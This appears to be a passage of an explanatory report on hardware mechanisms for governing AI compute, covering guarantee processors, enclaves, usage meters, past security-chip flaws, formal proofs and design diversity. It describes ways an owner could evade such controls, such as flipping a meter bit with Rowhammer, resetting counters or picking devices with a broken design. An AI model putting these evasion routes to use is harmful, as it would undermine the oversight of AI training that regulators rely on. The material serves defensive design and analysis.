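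Firmware can also spread one bug across many manufacturers. Most server firmware is built on EDK II, an open-source project whose code for starting a computer over a network has contained a faulty length calculation since April 2008. According to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026), an attacker on the network can crash the machine as it starts, and one who knows the exact firmware build may run code before the operating system loads. Google's engineers used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot still on. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. Governance firmware on the main core would be exposed to bugs like this one as well as to Meltdown and Spectre.

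An enclave is supposed to protect the logic from the owner's operating system, but it still depends on the same core and on settings that the operating system or hypervisor controls. RMPocalypse, which The Hacker News reported in October 2025, defeated AMD's SEV-SNP with a single eight-byte write.

An enclave also cannot record work that the owner runs outside it. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are developing systems that use enclaves to record how a model was trained. In EQTY Lab's version, the main processor and the GPU use built-in keys to sign a record of the software and data that the owner loaded. An auditor can check that record, but an accurate report of 300 units of computation would not rule out another 5,000 units run outside the enclave. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider enclaves useful for verifying declared work but not for enforcing limits. They think the security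 may be sufficient within one country, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it, but probably not against a sophisticated owner with unrestricted physical access.

### Leaving the main core

AI chips already contain small processors that could run governance logic. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU has 10 to 40 cores based on RISC-V. Some of them form the GPU System Processor, which has access to the entire GPU, including its memory controllers. Logic there could read the chip's counters directly, and the owner would struggle to alter signals that never leave the chip. However, only the manufacturer can add this logic.

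A security processor is still vulnerable through the parts of the chip that it shares. In the Mior attack, AMD's security processor worked correctly, but the chip's internal connections sent its reads and writes to the wrong place. Ordinary memory is another risk. Hastings describes Rowhammer, a flaw that researchers demonstrated in 2014. Memory cells are so close together that repeatedly reading one row can change bits in the rows beside it. The memory makers' first defence failed when attackers used many rows at once.

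Rowhammer matters for a meter because it can change data, which Meltdown and Spectre cannot do. In binary, a reading of 940 includes a bit worth 512. If that bit flipped from 1 to 0, the meter would read 428, and the owner would gain 512 units of computation. The security processor should therefore keep the meter in its own protected memory.

A separate chip shares the least with the owner's software, and outsiders can inspect it without seeing the AI chip's design. Its main difficulty is getting trustworthy information. An Nvidia H100 exchanges about 3,000 GB per second with its memory, 900 GB per second with neighbouring chips and 128 GB per second with the rest of the server and the network. A guarantee processor in the network card can monitor only data bound for the wider network, so it could miss a job that stays within one server. It could request the contents of the AI chip's memory,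 but they would pass through components that a sophisticated owner might tamper with.

Encryption can protect data travelling between enclosures. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it needs about 75 operations per byte. Encrypting the traffic with neighbouring chips would therefore require 67.5 trillion operations per second, about 3% of what an H100 can perform. Encrypting all traffic with the chip's memory would take about 11%, and encrypting traffic on the slowest link would take only 0.5%. Dedicated circuits could do the encryption without taking time from the AI chip. But if the owner compromised one guarantee processor, they could also use its keys to expose or falsify data from the processors that communicate with it.

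*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the guarantee processor a single point of failure and notes that nobody has established how much it would slow the AI chip. The paper suggests using existing counters for near-term domestic regulation, where companies cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements.

### Why a small security core escapes Spectre

Hu and colleagues divide speculative attacks into six steps, from preparing the predictor to measuring the trace. An attack works only if the processor reads the secret and leaves the trace before it finishes checking whether the access is allowed.

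A simple in-order core doesn't allow this. In the bounds-check example, it waits for array1_size before reading from array1, so it never obtains the secret.

Waiting would be far too slow for a main processor, which could lose the time to run thousands of instructions on each read from main memory. A security core would lose much less, because its programs and data can fit in a small memory beside it, where reads take only a few cycles. It also has little work to do. If signing a report took one second, an hourly report would occupy the core for less than 0.03% of the time. The owner's programs run on other cores, so they cannot train the security core's predictor or share its caches.

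In-order execution alone does not prevent leaks, as Arm's Cortex-A53 showed. The designer must also ensure that no memory read starts before the core has resolved every earlier branch. Even then, the leak in Reineke's toy processor, which comes from divisions that take varying amounts of time, would be just as large on the simplest core.

A guarantee processor that checks calculations needs more speed. Petrie and Aarne would like it to repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. Using large caches and speculation to reach that speed could make the processor vulnerable to Spectre. A safer design would keep the keys and the final decisions on a small core and give the heavy calculations to separate circuits that cannot access the keys.

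### Flaws that security chips have shared

Security chips have had serious flaws of their own. In October 2017, a team led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic disclosed ROCA, a flaw in a software library from the German chipmaker Infineon. The library generated keys in smart cards and in many trusted platform modules (TPMs), the components that store keys and check passwords in PCs. To save time, the library took the two secret primes of each RSA key from a formula that could produce only a tiny fraction of all suitable primes. This left a pattern in the public key that let an attacker calculate the private key.

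Estonia had to suspend the certificates of about 760,000 identity cards, and the flaw affected many more devices elsewhere. The chips had passed official security certification. An attacker didn't need to touch the card or run a program on it, so neither an enclosure nor a simple core would have helped.

The researchers estimated that breaking a common 2,048-bit key would cost up to about $40,000 in rented computing. Forging reports from 100,000 chips would then cost up to about $4 billion if each chip had a separate key, but only up to about $40,000 if one key certified all the others.

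Checkm8, a flaw in the boot ROM of Apple devices, became public in September 2019. The boot ROM is the first code a device runs and the root of trust for everything that follows. Apple writes this code into the chip during manufacture and cannot change it later, so it cannot patch the flaw. An error in how the code handled USB connections let someone with a cable run their own code as the device started. The flaw affected seven generations of chips, from the A5 to the A11, and hundreds of millions of devices, including every iPhone from the 4S to the X.

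The danger to most phone owners was limited because an attacker needed the phone, the effect ended when it restarted, and a separate security processor still protected data encrypted with the passcode. But an owner who wants to evade governance always has the device and can repeat the attack after every restart. The flaw also affected the T2, a separate security chip in Apple's Macs, because Apple had based it on the A10 phone chip. A separate chip offers less protection if it reuses code from the main processor.

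TPMs limit the number of wrong guesses at a PIN, and a short PIN is secure only while the count of wrong guesses survives. In November 2026, The Hacker News reported that researchers at the Technical University of Berlin could reset this count on AMD-based PCs and some Intel PCs by opening the case. They recovered a four-digit PIN from an AMD laptop and a six-digit PIN from an Intel one. A limit on computation would have the same weakness if the owner could reset the meter.

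### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Several large companies already support the two open designs that Petrie and Aarne suggest for a guarantee processor. Google and its partners announced one of the two, OpenTitan, in 2019, and the non-profit company lowRISC coordinates it. OpenTitan is a design for a complete security chip with a small in-order RISC-V core called Ibex. A company can manufacture it as a separate chip or build it into a larger one.

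Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started in 2022, is a block for data-centre chips that checks the firmware a chip starts with and signs statements about it. Like OpenTitan, it uses an in-order RISC-V core. Either design could therefore support a security processor on the main chip, while OpenTitan is the more natural starting point for a separate one.

Open designs allow outside inspection and spread the work of finding and fixing errors, but they also remove some of the variety between manufacturers. AMD's processors and Nvidia's GPUs have very different circuits, yet if both contained the same version of Caliptra, one error in its boot code could undermine attestations from both.

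EDK II shows the risk of relying too much on public inspection. Its source code was open and most server makers depended on it, yet the length error survived for 18 years. A root of trust should be easier to review because it is much smaller, but the checkm8 error was also in a small, critical piece of code. Reviewing the shared block also doesn't cover how each company connects it to the rest of the chip, which is what Mior exploited.

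A well-funded open design still seems better than several secret ones that few people have examined. Its users should plan for the possibility that all their products will need the same repair at once.

### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification proves mathematically that a design has a stated property in every case, whereas testing covers only the cases someone tries. For speculative leaks, the property can be a hardware-software contract, which specifies what a program may reveal as it runs, such as the addresses it reads.

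Let C(p, s) be everything that the contract allows program p to reveal when it starts with data s. Let O(p, s) be what an attacker can observe on the actual processor, with its caches and predictors in the same initial condition each time. The processor satisfies the contract if the following holds for every program p and every two sets of data s and t:

if C(p, s) = C(p, t), then O(p, s) = O(p, t).

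Suppose s and t differ only in a secret key. If a second proof shows that the program reveals the same permitted information for s and t, the attacker cannot tell the keys apart. Security requires both this proof about the software and the first proof about the hardware.

Reineke's toy processor violates its contract if the contract omits how long divisions take, because two runs that should look the same take different amounts of time. The designer can make every division take equally long, or change the contract to state that a division reveals whether the divisor is 0 or 1. The second option leaves the leak in place, but programmers then know to keep secrets out of divisors.

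*Triosecuris*, formerly SpecIBT (Baumann, Kim and colleagues, 2026), proves a software defence secure against Spectre attacks on bounds checks, indirect branches and returns. Before each indirect call, the program stores the intended destination in a register. The code at each possible destination compares that value with its own address. The two always match in normal execution, so a mismatch means the processor has followed a wrong prediction. The program then sets a flag that causes later reads to use address zero. A similar check protects returns.

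The method relies on an Intel hardware feature that forces indirect calls to land at marked entry points. Without it, the processor could mispredict a call's target and jump past the check.

The computer-checked proof, about 6,800 lines long, shows that a protected program reveals no more with speculation than the original program reveals without it. This holds for any program, not only carefully written cryptographic code. The guarantee is relative, so if the original program leaks a key through its ordinary timing, the protected version may still leak it.

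Baumann and colleagues proved this for a simple programming language and an idealised processor, but have not yet built the method into a real compiler. One of their assumptions is that only call instructions add entries to the return stack buffer. Inception violated that assumption on AMD's chips, where the core could add an entry for a call that did not exist. Inception doesn't refute the proof, which relies on Intel's feature, but it shows why someone must check the assumptions on each processor. The three variants don't include delayed writes (variant 4) or Meltdown.

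Physical leaks are usually outside the threat model too. Davoli and colleagues exclude power consumption and electromagnetic signals from the threat model for dfence, their instruction that holds back a single register. They also exclude changes in clock speed that depend on the data, and hardware that prefetches memory by treating data as addresses. These exclusions are reasonable for a program on a guarded server, but the owner of a governed chip can attach a probe to its power supply. A proof for governance logic would therefore need separate evidence on physical leaks.

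A proof can also establish the wrong property. Infineon's library generated prime numbers and its signatures were valid, so a proof of those two facts would have succeeded even though every key was weak.

Hastings notes that most hardware designs are not formally verified, partly because proving a whole design free of vulnerabilities is often impractical. But according to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia appears to have verified the security logic on its small GPU processors.

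### Would several designs be safer than one?

A regulator might require several designs so that one flaw could not affect every device. Suppose there are 100 million devices, and each design has a 10% chance per year of a serious flaw that affects every device using it. With one design, the chance that all 100 million devices fail in a given year is 10%. With five independent designs of 20 million devices each, that chance falls to 1 in 100,000 (0.1⁵), but the chance that at least one design fails rises to about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵).

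Now suppose the five designs share a component or an assumption that accounts for half of each one's risk, and that this common cause has a 5% chance of breaking all five at once. The total chance that all five fail is then also about 5%, because they are extremely unlikely to all fail for separate reasons.

| | One design | Five independent designs | Five designs, half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
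| Chance that all devices fail in a year | 10% | 0.001% | 5% |
| Chance that at least one design fails | 10% | 41% | 28% |
| Average number of devices affected per year | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The average damage is the same in every column. Variety only changes whether it comes in rare, very large failures or frequent, smaller ones.

The 10% rate is an assumption, and real rates depend heavily on the design. Intel's *Breaking the Root of Trust* reports that the company mitigated 21 hardware vulnerabilities in 2024, all of which its own researchers had found. The document compares Intel favourably with AMD, so it is not a neutral source, and it doesn't give the number of serious flaws. A small security core should have far fewer flaws than Intel's entire product range.

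Smaller failures, even if more frequent, are better for keeping lawful users at work. If one of five designs fails, the regulator can reject reports from devices that use it until the maker repairs the flaw, and the other 80 million devices continue as before. If all devices shared a single design, a failure would force the regulator to suspend every device or accept reports that might be false.

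Using different designs across a fleet protects against all devices failing at once, but it can help a determined evader, who may need only one broken design. A company that wants to train a model secretly on 20,000 devices can choose only devices with the design that failed, of which there are 20 million. If it can choose freely among the five designs, its chance of finding a usable flaw in a given year rises from 10% to 41%. Over ten years, the chance would be more than 99%, compared with 65% for one design.

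Putting two designs in every device avoids this problem if the evader has to defeat both. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 1%. If half of each design's risk is shared, that chance rises to about 5.3%, so removing common causes matters more than adding a second design. If both processors must approve every job, interruptions also become more likely, because a fault in either one could stop the device. Petrie and Aarne also warn that using several manufacturers may make it easier for one compromised processor to sabotage the chip.

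### Shared cryptography and discovery by AI

Chips that share no circuits or code usually still rely on the same few cryptographic algorithms. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased AI models. The statement doesn't name the algorithms, but it says the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. The two companies will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now as they had planned.

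One advantage of licensing is that the chip holds no secret a forger could use. A broken signature algorithm would remove that advantage. If a forger can calculate the private key from the public one, as with ROCA, they can issue licences for every chip that trusts that key. Petrie's design of 10,000 security blocks builds the signature check, which uses the ECDSA algorithm, into the circuits and stores the public keys in read-only memory. It is not publicly known whether the new weaknesses affect ECDSA, but if they did, no update could repair those blocks.

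Estonia could repair most of its ROCA-affected cards because they also supported a different kind of key. Governance logic needs a similar alternative from the start. Caliptra's second version includes circuits for post-quantum algorithms, but new algorithms can fail too. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system depended on HAWK at the time. A cautious design could require two signatures based on different mathematics, so a forger would have to break both.

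There seems to be no public case yet of AI discovering a new flaw in a processor's circuits. The closest well-documented example is the EDK II flaw, which human reviewers had missed for 18 years. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that the two companies' models found it independently. Google's system flagged it in May 2026, and Anthropic's model found it from the source code alone in early September.

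Similar work on hardware has begun. Intel's *Securing Hardware and Software for the AI Era with Project Glasswing* describes plans to use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to search drivers and firmware, with exploratory work on some hardware. Lyu and colleagues built AI agents that can already work out undocumented details of a processor by experiment. Their paper cites uGen, another agent system from 2026, which writes demonstrations of microarchitectural attacks.

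Such tools could make different designs more likely to fail around the same time, even if their flaws have nothing in common. Someone with a capable new model can examine all five designs in the same week and find a different error in each. Defenders can and should do the same before they manufacture the chips, because an error in a boot ROM lasts as long as the device is in use.
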